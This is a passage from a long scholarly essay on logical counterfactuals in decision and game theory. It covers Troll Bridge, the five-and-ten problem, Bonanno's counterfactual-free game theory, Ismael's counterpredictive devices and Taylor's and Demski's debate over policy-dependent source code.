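2. It must have proved that crossing yields something better, or else applied the chicken rule after proving that it wouldn't cross. Either way, arithmetic proves that it doesn't cross, since crossing can't have two different payoffs.
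3. But it does cross, and arithmetic can prove this too, by following the steps that led the agent to do so. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it.

The agent therefore wades through the stream. This isn't unreasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because the bridge is safe only if arithmetic is consistent, and a consistent system like Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. But the agent is also strangely certain that the bridge would have blown up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

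The mistake becomes more serious when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose the agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, which is a version of the chicken rule, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, when we would expect it to weigh a small risk against a reward of 10. It wouldn't cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion.

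Random exploration doesn't help either if the troll also counts exploring as a dumb reason to cross. Demski reports that one kind of learning agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. A simpler learner that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts optimistic enough.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agreed that the reasoning wasn't obviously pathological, but compared it to rejecting a chess move on the assumption that only a terrible player would make it, and that a terrible player will ruin the rest of the game. Reasoning this way, we may reject a good move merely because we don't usually make it. We have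 to work out where the move leads before we decide it is insane. This seems right for chess, and also for the version of Troll Bridge with probabilities, where the agent has no independent reason to think crossing is dumb.

Eisenstat's original version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, was aimed at Garrabrant's proposal to use proof length to identify the real consequences of an action. In this version, action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the agent takes action 1 only if it can find a proof, within some length limit, that the action yields 10. There is a short proof that action 1 yields 0. There is also a proof that it yields 10, but that proof has to be long, because the agent would take action 1 if it found the proof, so judging by proof length gives the wrong answer.

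Eisenstat called the reasoning "causally backwards" because it goes from the agent's action to the conclusion that the search for a proof must have succeeded, although the search causes the action. In a causal network, we would avoid this by cutting the links from the action to its causes. Eisenstat thought nobody yet had a good equivalent for logic.

### Two attempts to define the missing "if"

An equivalent of the cut would let us work out what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it doesn't give. A statement about what would follow in such a case is a logical counterfactual, or "counterpossible". In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) tested two ways of defining counterpossibles, using a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. The payoffs are the same as in Bonanno's example, ranging from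 3 for a lone defector to 0 for a lone cooperator.

In a causal network, the actions of the two identical programs are separate variables. If we change one and hold the other fixed, defecting always yields 1 more. But this comparison includes cases in which identical programs do different things, which is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt therefore adds a variable for the algorithm that both programs run. Setting this variable to "cooperate" makes both programs cooperate and yields 2, while setting it to "defect" yields 1, so the program cooperates.

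To draw this network, we need to know which parts of the world run the same algorithm. This may be hard to tell if the other program is in a different language or somebody has disguised its code. The opponent also may not be an exact copy of the agent. Suppose it does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. But the network gives these values only if it already contains the 80% link. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general method for finding such links, or for working out how changing one mathematical fact should affect others.

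Their second attempt uses proofs and needs no network. The program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this outcome". In the prisoner's dilemma, it can't prove that either action yields 3, but it can prove that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. The proof itself establishes that the other program is a copy.

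This works when the program is analysing itself, for the reasons Benson-Tilsen gave, but fails when we use it to find the best option for a different program. Suppose High yields 3, Med 2 and Low 1, and we ask what would be best for a program that always chooses Low. We can prove that it doesn't choose Med, and it follows that if it chooses Med, it gets 3. If we test Med before High, we conclude that Med is its best option. So a theorist who can predict an agent can't use these conditionals to say what the agent should have done.

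The proof method also requires a proof that some action leads to a good outcome, and no such proof may exist if chance is involved or other agents are trying to predict the program. If we use probabilities instead, we face the familiar problem of conditioning on an action with probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein ended by asking which laws of logic an algorithm would break by giving a different output, and they weren't sure the question meant anything.

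In Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent must work out what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different result. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both must show 7336. In Newcomb's problem, the oracle predicts the agent's choice by, in effect, running the agent's decision procedure in advance. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines a different prediction, which would leave one box empty, so it takes only one.

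A deterministic procedure gives the same output for the same input in every possible world. If an agent's procedure outputs taking one box in Newcomb's problem, there is no possible world in which it outputs taking both given the same input. Lewis's rule makes every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part true, so taking both boxes would make the agent a billionaire and would also leave it penniless. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the lack of a satisfactory account of such conditionals is the main drawback of their functional decision theory compared with causal decision theory.

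One alternative was for the agent to ask what would happen if it used a different procedure, which is possible. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the oracle predicted the procedure that the agent actually uses. To keep the prediction accurate, the agent would have to imagine that the oracle's model of the old procedure behaved like the new one, which is again impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can easily reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, though that supposition may well be contradictory. This reply is reasonable for an agent that hasn't worked out its own output. But a mathematician who has proved the conjecture can derive anything from its denial, and the agent in the five-and-ten problem is in the same position.

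### An open problem

*Embedded Agency* contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside, so he can treat the result as a function of the buttons he presses. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve, so her choice is itself a fact about that world. Since she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is better than the others. One open problem is how an agent should reason about what would happen if it took action B, given a proof that it will take action A.

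Demski and Garrabrant considered the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals to find. From outside, we can easily say that the agent should take the $10, because we can imagine putting a different agent in its place. But that already divides the world into an agent and everything else, and making that division is most of the problem. They thought that calling counterfactuals subjective still left something to explain, because people do manage to take the $10 and nobody can yet say how. The example, which they didn't intend as a prediction about future machines, matters because standard methods can go wrong on it even though everything about it is known.

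Later work addresses parts of the problem. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) shows that standard Bayesian decision theory can contradict itself when the value of an option depends on what the agent chooses, because the theory assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The paper develops an alternative for agents with limited reasoning ability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two that avoid this. An agent with consistent beliefs about itself still needs a way to work out what would happen if it took an action it knows it won't take.

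*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents will preserve their own properties over time. It replaces proofs with expected utility, partly because Löb's theorem had caused serious trouble for agents that must prove their actions are good. This avoids one obstacle, but Troll Bridge shows that an agent that uses probabilities can still be misled by a proof it finds.

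Logicians have also tried to stop impossible suppositions from implying everything. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, give the example of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. If he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, but sick children in Afghanistan would not have been cured. Their logic allows the claim about surprise to be true and the claim that the children would have been cured to be false, by adding impossible worlds and a function that selects the relevant ones for each supposition. But the logic doesn't determine which worlds the function should select for "this program takes the $10". Someone could choose worlds in which the program gets $10 or worlds in which it gets nothing, so a decision theory would still need a rule for choosing correctly between them. Jessica Taylor has proposed two alternatives that don't use logical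 counterfactuals.

Slepnev's original idea therefore works only if the agent can't settle which action it will take before it compares its actions with material conditionals. If it can, it can prove any conditional about the others, and those proofs can then determine what it does. The chicken rule prevents this by ensuring that the agent's own proofs don't rule out any action, which is roughly what Shmi meant by a possible future. The rule doesn't protect the theorist, because she may be able to predict what the agent will do. But she could choose to describe only the beliefs it holds before choosing, while every action still counts as possible.

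## Game theory without counterfactuals, 2013 to 2021

Giacomo Bonanno, an economist at the University of California, Davis, has built a version of game theory that describes players only by what they do and what they believe just before acting. He began with *A dynamic epistemic characterization of backward induction without counterfactuals* (Bonanno, 2013). His work is the most developed attempt to explain play without saying what anyone would have done at a point the game never reached, so it is a good test of Wentworth's claim that game theory can't avoid such statements.

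### States without strategies

In Aumann's models, a state of the world gives every player a strategy, which includes moves that nobody makes. The states in *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno, 2014) specify only one play of the game, from the first move to the last. Moves take place at dates 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each state and date, the model lists the states that the player about to move considers possible. It specifies no beliefs for players who aren't moving, including anyone who never gets a turn.

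These beliefs must be consistent, and the player must be aware of having them. She must know that it is her turn, though she may be wrong about which earlier moves led to it. For every action available to her, she must also consider possible at least one state in which she takes it. Bonanno's models therefore describe pre-choice beliefs, which don't rule out any of the player's available actions.

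His definition of rationality is very weak. A player is irrational only if she believes that the worst possible result of some other action is better than the best possible result of the action she takes. Suppose the parents in the ransom game think the kidnapper might either shoot or release the child. Refusing could then mean a loss of 1 or 100, and paying means a loss of 5, so both choices count as rational. The weak definition makes the theorems stronger, because whatever follows from it also holds for players who maximise their expected payoffs. The definition also applies only to moves that players actually make.

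To get backward induction, Bonanno adds a condition called forward belief in rationality. It holds in a state if every player who moves is rational, believes that all later movers will be rational, believes that they will believe this about those who move after them, and so on.

He compares this condition with a procedure that uses only the game tree. Generalised backward induction starts with the last choices and deletes any action that is certain to pay the player less than some other available action. It then moves back a step and does the same, assuming that nobody will take a deleted action later. When it reaches the start, it leaves a set of plays. For finite games in which players always know how many moves have been made, Bonanno proved two results:

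- In any model of the game, if forward belief in rationality holds in a state, the procedure leaves the play that occurs in that state.
- Every game has a model in which each play that the procedure leaves occurs in some state where forward belief in rationality holds.

The condition excludes exactly what the procedure excludes. If players see all earlier moves and no two endings tie in a way that matters, only the ordinary backward induction play is left. The 2013 version also required the first player to have correct beliefs and to believe that the next player would too. The 2014 version drops this requirement, so it works even if the players are wrong about each other.

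The theorem doesn't settle what Bob should think if Ann surprises him by going on in the centipede game, which is what Aumann and Stalnaker disagreed about. Forward belief in rationality assumes an answer, since it has Ann believe that if she goes on, Bob will still expect her to choose rationally at her next turn. But this is now a belief Ann has when she moves, and the theory needs no further fact about Bob.

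### The ransom game again

The ransom game has four plays, so a model of it can have just four states. Suppose the kidnapper is reluctant and the players have the beliefs that forward belief in rationality requires. If the kidnapper reaches his last move, he considers both shooting and releasing the child possible, and sees that releasing is better. If the parents move, they consider two plays possible, one in which they pay and one in which they refuse and he releases the child. At the start, the kidnapper considers two plays possible, one in which he stays home and one in which he takes the child, the parents refuse and he releases the child. The table shows which choices are rational given these beliefs.

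| Play | His first choice | The parents' choice | His last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stays home | Rational | None | None |
| He kidnaps, they pay | Irrational | Irrational | None |
| He kidnaps, they refuse, he releases | Irrational | Rational | Rational |
| He kidnaps, they refuse, he shoots | Irrational | Rational | Irrational |

The first play is the only one without an irrational choice, so the theory predicts that he stays home. In that state, only his own beliefs at date 0 matter. The model includes his belief about what the parents will do if he takes the child, but it doesn't specify what they would have done.

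If he is ruthless, the parents expect him to shoot if they refuse to pay. The only play without an irrational choice is then the one in which he takes the child and they pay. The model specifies his beliefs when he takes the child and theirs when they pay. He never has to choose between shooting and releasing the child, so in this state the model doesn't specify which he would have chosen.

The first prediction depends on forward belief in rationality. Without it, parents who are convinced that the reluctant kidnapper will shoot can rationally pay, and he can rationally take the child because he expects them to. Bonanno calls this a self-confirming play. The players who move are rational, feel certain of what will follow from each of their possible actions, and are right about what follows from the ones they take. *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (Bonanno, 2018) proves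 that these are exactly the plays that Nash equilibria produce, provided that players see all earlier moves and nobody moves twice. The kidnapper can move twice, so the theorem doesn't cover the ransom game, but checking the game's four plays gives the same result. Staying home and paying the ransom are the only self-confirming plays, and the only ones that Nash equilibria produce.

A player who moves twice causes trouble in some games. Suppose Ann can stay out of a game and get 2, or go in and choose between a and b while Bob also makes a choice. She gets at most 3 from a and at most 1 from b. She might go in because she expects to choose a and get 3, then change her mind about what Bob will do and choose b. Forward belief in rationality allows this. A theory based on strategies rules it out, because "go in, then choose b" is always worse than staying out. Bonanno accepts that this may look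 like a weakness, but says that at the start Ann can only predict her later choice, not make it. We can exclude such cases by requiring players to predict their own later moves correctly. Bonanno's view seems reasonable for a physical agent, because a plan is a present state of the agent that may change before the agent acts.

### What the theory declines to predict

A game that Bonanno takes from Andrés Perea shows what we lose by leaving out strategies. Ann can end the game at once and get 3, or go on, in which case she and Bob choose at the same time. If she goes on, only one ending gives her more than 3, and it requires Bob to make a choice that is bad for him whatever she does. Under forward induction, but not backward induction, Bob treats Ann's decision to go on as a sign that she is hoping for that ending, so the two theories give him different replies. But both predict that Ann ends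 the game at once, so they disagree only about a choice that Bob never makes. Bonanno asks whether we need to settle such questions.

We don't need counterfactuals if we only want to predict what rational players will do. But a police negotiator deciding whether to advise a kidnapped child's parents not to pay needs to know what the kidnapper would do if they refused. If the parents are in fact going to pay, she can't learn this from a complete description of what everyone does and believes during the game.

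Other theorists have kept the more ambitious aim. In 2009, Antonio Penta proposed a procedure that deletes strategies together with the beliefs that players would have at each point. Penta's 2024 working paper, *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, deals with the logic of backward induction in games without perfect information, including games in which players lack information about each other's payoffs.

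### The mislabelled taps

Even in Bonanno's models, a player has to think something like "if I refuse, he will shoot". Gibbard and Harper held that such thoughts are counterfactuals, as did Aumann. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno, 2020) treats them as only material conditionals, which are true whenever the "if" part is false.

His example is Bob, who wants a hot shower in a cold hotel bathroom. The right tap has a "c" on it and the left tap has no label. Bob assumes that "c" stands for "cold", but he is in Italy, where it stands for *caldo*, which means "hot". There are four possible worlds:

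| World | Plumbing | Tap Bob turns on | Water he gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left cold, right hot | Left | Cold |
| 2 | Left hot, right cold | Left | Hot |
| 3 | Left hot, right cold | Right | Cold |
| 4 | Left cold, right hot | Right | Hot |

Because Bob is wrong about the plumbing, he considers only worlds 2 and 3 possible. "If I turn on the left tap, I will get hot water" is materially true in both, so he believes it. He likewise believes that if he turns on the right tap, he will get cold water. The rational choice is therefore the left tap, which puts him in world 1 with a cold shower. In world 4 he chooses irrationally and gets the hot shower he wanted.

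In world 3, "if I turn on the left tap, I will get cold water" is also true, because Bob doesn't turn on the left tap there. The only reason he doesn't believe this conditional is that it is false in world 2, where he turns on the left tap and gets hot water. For each action, there must be at least one world in which Bob takes it, to rule out false claims about its results. This is why Bonanno assumes that the agent considers every available action possible.

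Once Bob has decided on the left tap, he no longer considers world 3 possible, so any material conditional about what happens if he turns on the right one is trivially true for him. Bonanno accepts that material conditionals are then useless. He proposes that, after the decision, "if I were to turn on the right tap, I would get cold water" is true if and only if Bob believed the matching material conditional before he decided. The same goes for "if I had turned on the right tap", as long as nothing has surprised him since. This neatly accounts for the parents who have decided to pay. They can no longer comfortably say "if we refuse, he will shoot", but they can still give as their reason what they believed before deciding.

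The conditionals become much less reliable when they are about someone else's choice. In a story that Bonanno adapts from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and Keith DeRose, Pete and Gus each draw one of three cards numbered 1 to 3. Pete can quit and keep $1,000, or he can play. If he plays, he doubles his money if his card is higher than Gus's and loses everything if it is lower. Pete has the 1 and Gus has the 2. Zack has seen only Gus's card and is sure that Pete won't play if he knows he will lose, so he concludes that if Pete plays, he will win. Jack has seen both cards and concludes that if Pete plays, he will lose. Both have reasoned well, and if Pete quits, both conditionals are materially true.

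But Pete would be foolish to act on Zack's conditional. Zack has used a prediction about Pete's choice to rule out the worlds in which Pete plays and loses, and Pete can't rely on that prediction while making the choice. Krzyżanowska's *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (2020) notes that decision theorists distrust indicative conditionals because they can mislead an agent in this way. It argues that many are still useful, and suggests telling the useful ones from the misleading ones by the inference behind each.

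### Not knowing what you will choose

Bonanno assumes that an agent never rules out any of her options before choosing. He defends this by appealing to a view that the philosopher Isaac Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". If you already know what you will choose, you have nothing left to decide. The view applies only to the choice you are making now. Bonanno quotes Itzhak Gilboa, who says that we may be quite sure we won't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow, because we can treat tomorrow's decision as one that a different agent will make. So while the kidnapper is considering his first move, he may predict his last move but not his first. It also follows that a player can't know in advance that her choice will be rational, even if it will be.

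Levi himself held the stronger thesis that you can't even assign probabilities to your options while you are deciding. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examined two arguments for it. The first relies on measuring how likely someone thinks something is by the odds at which she would bet on it. If we offer Bob a bet that he will turn on the left tap, he can make sure he wins. Whether he accepts depends on how much he would win and how much he minds which tap he uses, so the odds don't measure how likely he thinks he is to turn it on. The second argument is that such probabilities would not help anyone choose. Rabinowicz thought that nobody had made a compelling case for the thesis, and Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

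Hájek also attacked the thesis, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). If you will choose between red and white wine at dinner tonight, you may well have some idea now of how likely you are to choose red. Hájek sees no reason why having that idea should become irrational as soon as you start thinking about the choice. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova agrees that some arguments for the thesis are bad, but objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis.

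Bonanno agrees with Levi, but his models don't need Levi's full thesis. They require only that the parents consider it possible that they will refuse to pay, and parents who are 99% sure they will pay still do. When Bonanno adds probabilities, he refuses to assign any to the agent's own actions. But his formula for expected payoffs uses only the probabilities of the circumstances, and an agent who has those could also have a forecast of her own choice. So Hájek could be right about the wine, and Bonanno's theory would still fail only if the agent were certain of what she will do.

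### Machines that defy predictions

The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that even a deterministic agent can't be certain of this in advance. She describes a box with a red light and a green light. When the box is told which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. Such a box is easy to build and could be deterministic. Suppose that a machine in the same world has unlimited computing power and unlimited knowledge of the past, and has to tell the box its prediction. The prediction will always be wrong, even though the past and the laws determine which light comes on.

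Part of Ismael's explanation is that nothing inside a world can know enough about it to deduce its future. In Newton's physics, however many past events we list, the laws allow an unlisted object to change what happens next. We would also need to know that the list is complete, and nobody inside the world can find that out. The other part is that the prediction is one of the causes of what the box does. Faster calculation wouldn't help, because the box doesn't act until it has the prediction.

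A prediction can also make itself true. If we ask a machine what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct, so it doesn't need evidence and can pick the answer whose effects it prefers. Ismael thinks a decision is like this, because you can't be wrong about what you are deciding, even if you then fail to do it. If you simulated your own decision beforehand, the result would be one more thing to consider, and you could decide the opposite.

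This is a good reason for an agent to treat its options as open even if it believes in determinism. But it doesn't show that every deterministic agent is ignorant of what it will do. The box falsifies predictions because somebody built it to, and we could as easily build a box that flashes green whatever we tell it. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the more cautious claim that if an agent is free to choose, its action will not always be predictable, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it doesn't choose at random. This claim is compatible with many agents being predictable, including by themselves.

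A program that proves theorems about its own source code may be one of them. Suppose Bob is such a program and, before comparing the two taps, proves that he will turn on the left one. World 3 is then never among the worlds he considers possible, so he believes both that the water will be hot if he turns on the right tap and that it will be cold if he does. After an ordinary decision, Bonanno can use what Bob believed earlier, but this Bob has no such earlier belief. If the proof is spurious, one of these useless conditionals can even determine which tap he chooses.

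Bonanno's definition of a model excludes agents like this. That limit is reasonable for a theory of human players, but a reductive account must also specify which physical systems meet the condition, and being deterministic is not enough. One way to build a system that meets it is the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. Such an agent is a version of Ismael's box that defies only its own proofs.

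### Where the outcomes come from

The tap example raises another problem, even if Bob has no idea what he will do. Bonanno's model includes a function R(a, e), which gives the outcome of taking action a in circumstances e. Bob turns on the left tap, but the function also has an entry for turning on the right tap with the actual plumbing, which is "hot water". This looks very much like a statement of what would have happened if he had turned on the right tap. A reviewer of Bonanno's paper noted that one could read an ordinary decision table as a list of counterfactuals. Bonanno's models of games have no separate function for outcomes, but the rules of the game specify them. The ransom game's rules give the reluctant kidnapper a payoff of −10 if he shoots after a refusal, whether or not he ever does.

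In the 2014 paper, Bonanno replied that he claims to avoid only the tools that philosophers associate with counterfactuals, namely rankings of worlds by similarity and complete policies for revising beliefs after every possible surprise. He doesn't claim to avoid conditionals or hypothetical thinking completely. In 2020 he compared avoiding these tools to replacing a difficult proof of a theorem with an elementary one. But in his chapter on the prisoner's dilemma, he recommended models that use pre-choice beliefs and no counterfactuals, then concluded that evaluating alternatives "requires the use of counterfactuals".

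The reply is partly fair, because his theorems don't need a ranking of worlds, and that is a considerable simplification. But he still relies on R, and determinism makes R hard to interpret.

The difficulty comes from a condition Bonanno places on the agent's beliefs. Any circumstances she considers possible with one action, she must also consider possible with every other action. In Newcomb's problem, she therefore can't believe that the opaque box will be full if she takes it alone and empty if she takes both, so she takes both. The condition also stops her from believing that the circumstances determine what she will do. Bonanno says that someone deciding has to believe she is free to choose, though she "might be delusional about this".

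The condition is harmless in the taps example because the plumbing doesn't determine which tap Bob turns on. But if the world is deterministic and e includes the state of Bob's brain and of everything else in the world that morning, then e and the laws of nature rule out his turning on one of the two taps. The condition then requires Bob to treat a world that breaks those laws as possible, and R has to specify what water he gets there. To avoid this, we have to leave whatever determines Bob's action out of e. McCarthy and Hayes faced the same choice when they decided where to cut an automaton's output line.

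Bonanno defends the condition with a story about Paul, who is wondering whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to press it, and is sure that he isn't a psychopath. A friend then tells him about a study in which every psychopath was equally sure. If Paul treats his confidence as evidence that he is a psychopath, he may decide not to press the button. But the friend adds that all the psychopaths in the study chose to press a similar button. If Paul now treats his decision not to press as evidence, he should conclude that he isn't a psychopath, and press it. Bonanno thinks this circle shows that agents shouldn't treat their own beliefs or choices as evidence.

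An agent who treats her own plan as evidence can be left unable to settle on a choice. Suzie, who had to bet on whether the distant past determined her to lower her hand, does not have this problem. If she plans to lower it, her plan is evidence that she will win $1, so she has no reason to change her mind. Under Bonanno's condition, she must ignore this evidence and give the past the same probabilities whichever hand movement she considers. She will then raise her hand and lose $1.

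## Whether anything makes a counterfactual true in a deterministic world, 2019 to 2022

Bonanno's function R has an entry for the tap that Bob doesn't turn on. Someone could fill in that entry wrongly, so something ought to make it right or wrong. In his 2019 post, Wentworth looked for that something in a simple electrical circuit, an example he took from the forum member steve2152. If we connect a 1,000-ohm resistor to a supply that holds the voltage at 1 volt, a current of 1 milliamp flows through it. If the supply instead holds the current at 1 milliamp, the voltage across the resistor is 1 volt. An engineer would say that the voltage causes the current in the first circuit and the current causes the voltage in the second, although the readings are identical.

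The circuits behave differently only if somebody changes a part. Voltage equals current times resistance, so a resistor of 2,000 ohms would have these effects:

| | Voltage supply | Current supply |
|---|---|---|
| Original resistor | 1 volt, 1 milliamp | 1 volt, 1 milliamp |
| Resistor of 2,000 ohms | 1 volt, 0.5 milliamps | 2 volts, 1 milliamp |

Wentworth takes the engineer's causal claims to be about the second row. "Voltage causes current" is the right model of the circuit with the voltage supply because it correctly predicts what a new resistor would do in that circuit. After Kokotajlo objected to the word "can", Wentworth said that such counterfactuals are in our model, but he still held that the world constrains which models are useful.

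He had already described one such constraint. We choose the questions, but the world makes some sets of them much easier to answer together. A few numbers about each component of a circuit are enough to answer a whole class of questions about voltages and currents. But if we want to know one voltage, the mass of one component, and the remainder when we divide the number of protons in a wire by three, we need completely different information for each. In the comments, Charlie Steiner suggested that it could be a fact about the world that agents like us predict better if they build causal models by certain rules. Wentworth thought the rules might not depend on agents like us, since if we left the circuit in the woods, animals would sometimes turn its knob and the weather would alter its resistance.

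Another commenter, Ruby, pointed out that a real current supply is typically a voltage supply that keeps adjusting itself to hold the current steady, so voltage drives current inside the box even where the engineer says the opposite. Wentworth replied that, similarly, turning a thermostat's knob changes the room's temperature, although the mechanism is a loop in which temperature also controls the burner. Which causal model is right therefore depends on how much detail we include.

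FactorialCode, also in the comments, found causal arrows unnatural here. A circuit's description gives a set of equations, and we answer a counterfactual by changing the description and solving the new equations. This seems the clearest account of the example. The supplies actually differ in their internal wiring, and the laws of electricity apply to circuits with any wiring. We only have to decide which part to change, which is easy because we can remove a resistor without disturbing the supply. Changing an agent's action while leaving everything else alone is much harder. To make the parents in the ransom game refuse, we would have to change something about the parents, and we could do that in many ways.

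### A robot that reads its own code

In 2020, Jessica Taylor made this difficulty more precise with the example of a robot that learns its source code is a program called A. The robot believes that it can take either action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time, and A returns X. The robot would still like to believe that it could have taken Y. That would require a possible world, with the same laws of physics, in which A returns Y from the same observations. But A's output is a mathematical fact, so no such world exists. Lewis could offer a world in which a small miracle in the robot's wiring makes it take Y while A still returns X, but in that world the robot has malfunctioned rather than chosen differently.

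The robot would use a logical counterfactual to work out what follows if A returns Y. Taylor thought no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals could exist, because anyone who reasons about such a counterfactual world for long enough will reach a contradiction. She offered two alternatives.

According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know which action it will take, so it can use material conditionals to compare actions, as Slepnev's program and Bonanno's players do. Once it knows that it took X, its conditionals about taking Y are useless.

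Taylor worried mainly that this view makes choices hard to judge from outside. An action can be undetermined from the robot's perspective but determined from that of someone with a faster computer, so the two will accept different conditionals. One reader replied that this disagreement is harmless because whoever knows more is more likely to be right. But extra knowledge doesn't help here, because Soares and Fallenstein found that someone who can already predict a choice can't use these conditionals to judge it.

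Taylor called her other alternative "policy-dependent source code". A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. One program can't produce two different policies. So if the robot's policy had been to take Y on reading that its code was A, its code would have been a different program, B, and it would have read B instead. The robot was wrong to ask what would have happened if it had read A and then taken Y, because no robot running A does that.

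This avoids the contradiction by changing the past. If the robot runs B, its programmers wrote B, and something must have led them to write it. If we trace the causes back far enough, we reach different initial conditions, different laws or a random event that turned out differently. Dorr's account of counterfactuals likewise changes the past all the way back. Taylor's proposal also abandons the usual assumption that what an agent observes depends only on what it has already done, because the code the robot reads today depends on how it would act tomorrow.

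The proposal also doesn't specify which program B is. Taylor acknowledged this but thought it makes no difference in most decision problems. A reader suggested using A with one exception added, so that it returns Y in this situation and otherwise behaves normally. This comes from Pearl's method for counterfactuals, and Taylor accepted it as the version of her idea that changes the code least. But she noted that the troll in Troll Bridge might count such an exception as a dumb reason to cross.

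Taylor had been a nonrealist until shortly before, but at this point she found policy-dependent source code more convincing.

### Demski's objections

Abram Demski had also become less sympathetic to nonrealism, but he thought Taylor had tied it to the wrong conditional. One of his reasons was what he called the happy dance problem. Suppose an agent is equally likely to receive good or bad news and considers the policy "if the news is bad, dance". Read as a material conditional, this is true whenever the news is good, so supposing it to be true makes good news more likely, even though a plan to dance at bad news is no reason to expect good news. If the agent gives itself a one in ten chance of dancing at bad news, the probability of good news rises from 50% to 0.5/0.55, or about 91%.

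Taylor answered that the agent should hear the news before it considers dancing. Demski agreed that the problem then disappears, since supposing the conditional is the same as supposing that the agent dances. But the problem remains for agents that commit to a whole policy before seeing any evidence, and Taylor's second alternative requires such agents.

Demski thought a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities and treat them as basic, as Popper did. An agent could then be certain that it won't cross the troll's bridge and still expect a crossing to go well. He believed this would solve both Troll Bridge and the five-and-ten problem. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he called the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics. He thought an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, but he hadn't worked out a detailed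 theory and was still worried about Troll Bridge.

This is a natural position for a nonrealist, since these probabilities are states of the agent and don't have to match any fact about the action it doesn't take. But very little restricts them. An agent that always wades through the stream could think the bridge is 99% likely to hold or 99% likely to explode, and nothing it sees would show it was wrong. Superstitions about untried moves survive in repeated games for the same reason.

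Demski objected to policy-dependent source code because worlds with different code may be too unlike ours to guide a choice. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two paths and has learned over many turns that the left one pays $10 and the right one $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. Such a program might exist mostly in very strange worlds, where the right path may well pay $100. The agent would then go right because of the payoff in those worlds, although going right pays $5 in its own.

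Demski made this more concrete with a series of programs, each with a built-in exception. Program N goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of these programs run in worlds with very high rewards, one of that tenth probably has N near 10. Whenever the agent's share of right turns falls to about 10%, going right starts to look like evidence that it lives in that program's high-reward world. The agent might therefore never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admitted that he was guessing about how such an agent would reason.

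Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are even stranger in this case. If an agent that seems to want money goes right for $5, then going right may be the way to get the most money, the agent may want something else, or it may not be maximising anything. A logical counterfactual keeps the code fixed, which leaves only the first explanation, the hardest to believe. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this but still expected it to fail on his problem. His doubt seems justified, because a world can be consistent and still be a bad guide to action, as in the case of Jack's limousine.

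Demski also argued that nonrealists rely on counterfactuals without noticing. If we treat a program as a function A from observations to actions, A(tails) is what the agent does on seeing the coin land tails, even if it landed heads. His test for a real counterfactual is that it can be true or false whether or not its "if" part is true. Once we know that the coin landed heads, the material conditional "if tails, the agent pays" is automatically true, and the probability of paying given tails is undefined if calculated as a ratio. But "A(tails) = pay" can still be true or false, so anyone who uses it has accepted a fact about what the agent would have done.

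Taylor answered that "A(tails) = pay" is an ordinary fact of logic. Anyone can run A on the input "tails" and see what it returns, without supposing anything impossible. She wanted to avoid only logical counterfactuals, which suppose that A returns something it doesn't, and did not object to causal claims about machines that run programs. Demski accepted that this avoids the problem. However, A(tails) describes what the robot would have done only if the robot would still have been running A correctly after seeing tails, which is a counterfactual about hardware.

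### Actions that use up the starting point

Later in 2020, Taylor went back to nonrealism, though not confidently, after modelling the five-and-ten problem in linear logic. In this logic, a statement works like a coin in a vending machine, because using it in a proof uses it up. The agent begins with the statement "Start" and has two rules:

- TakeFive turns Start into End and $5.
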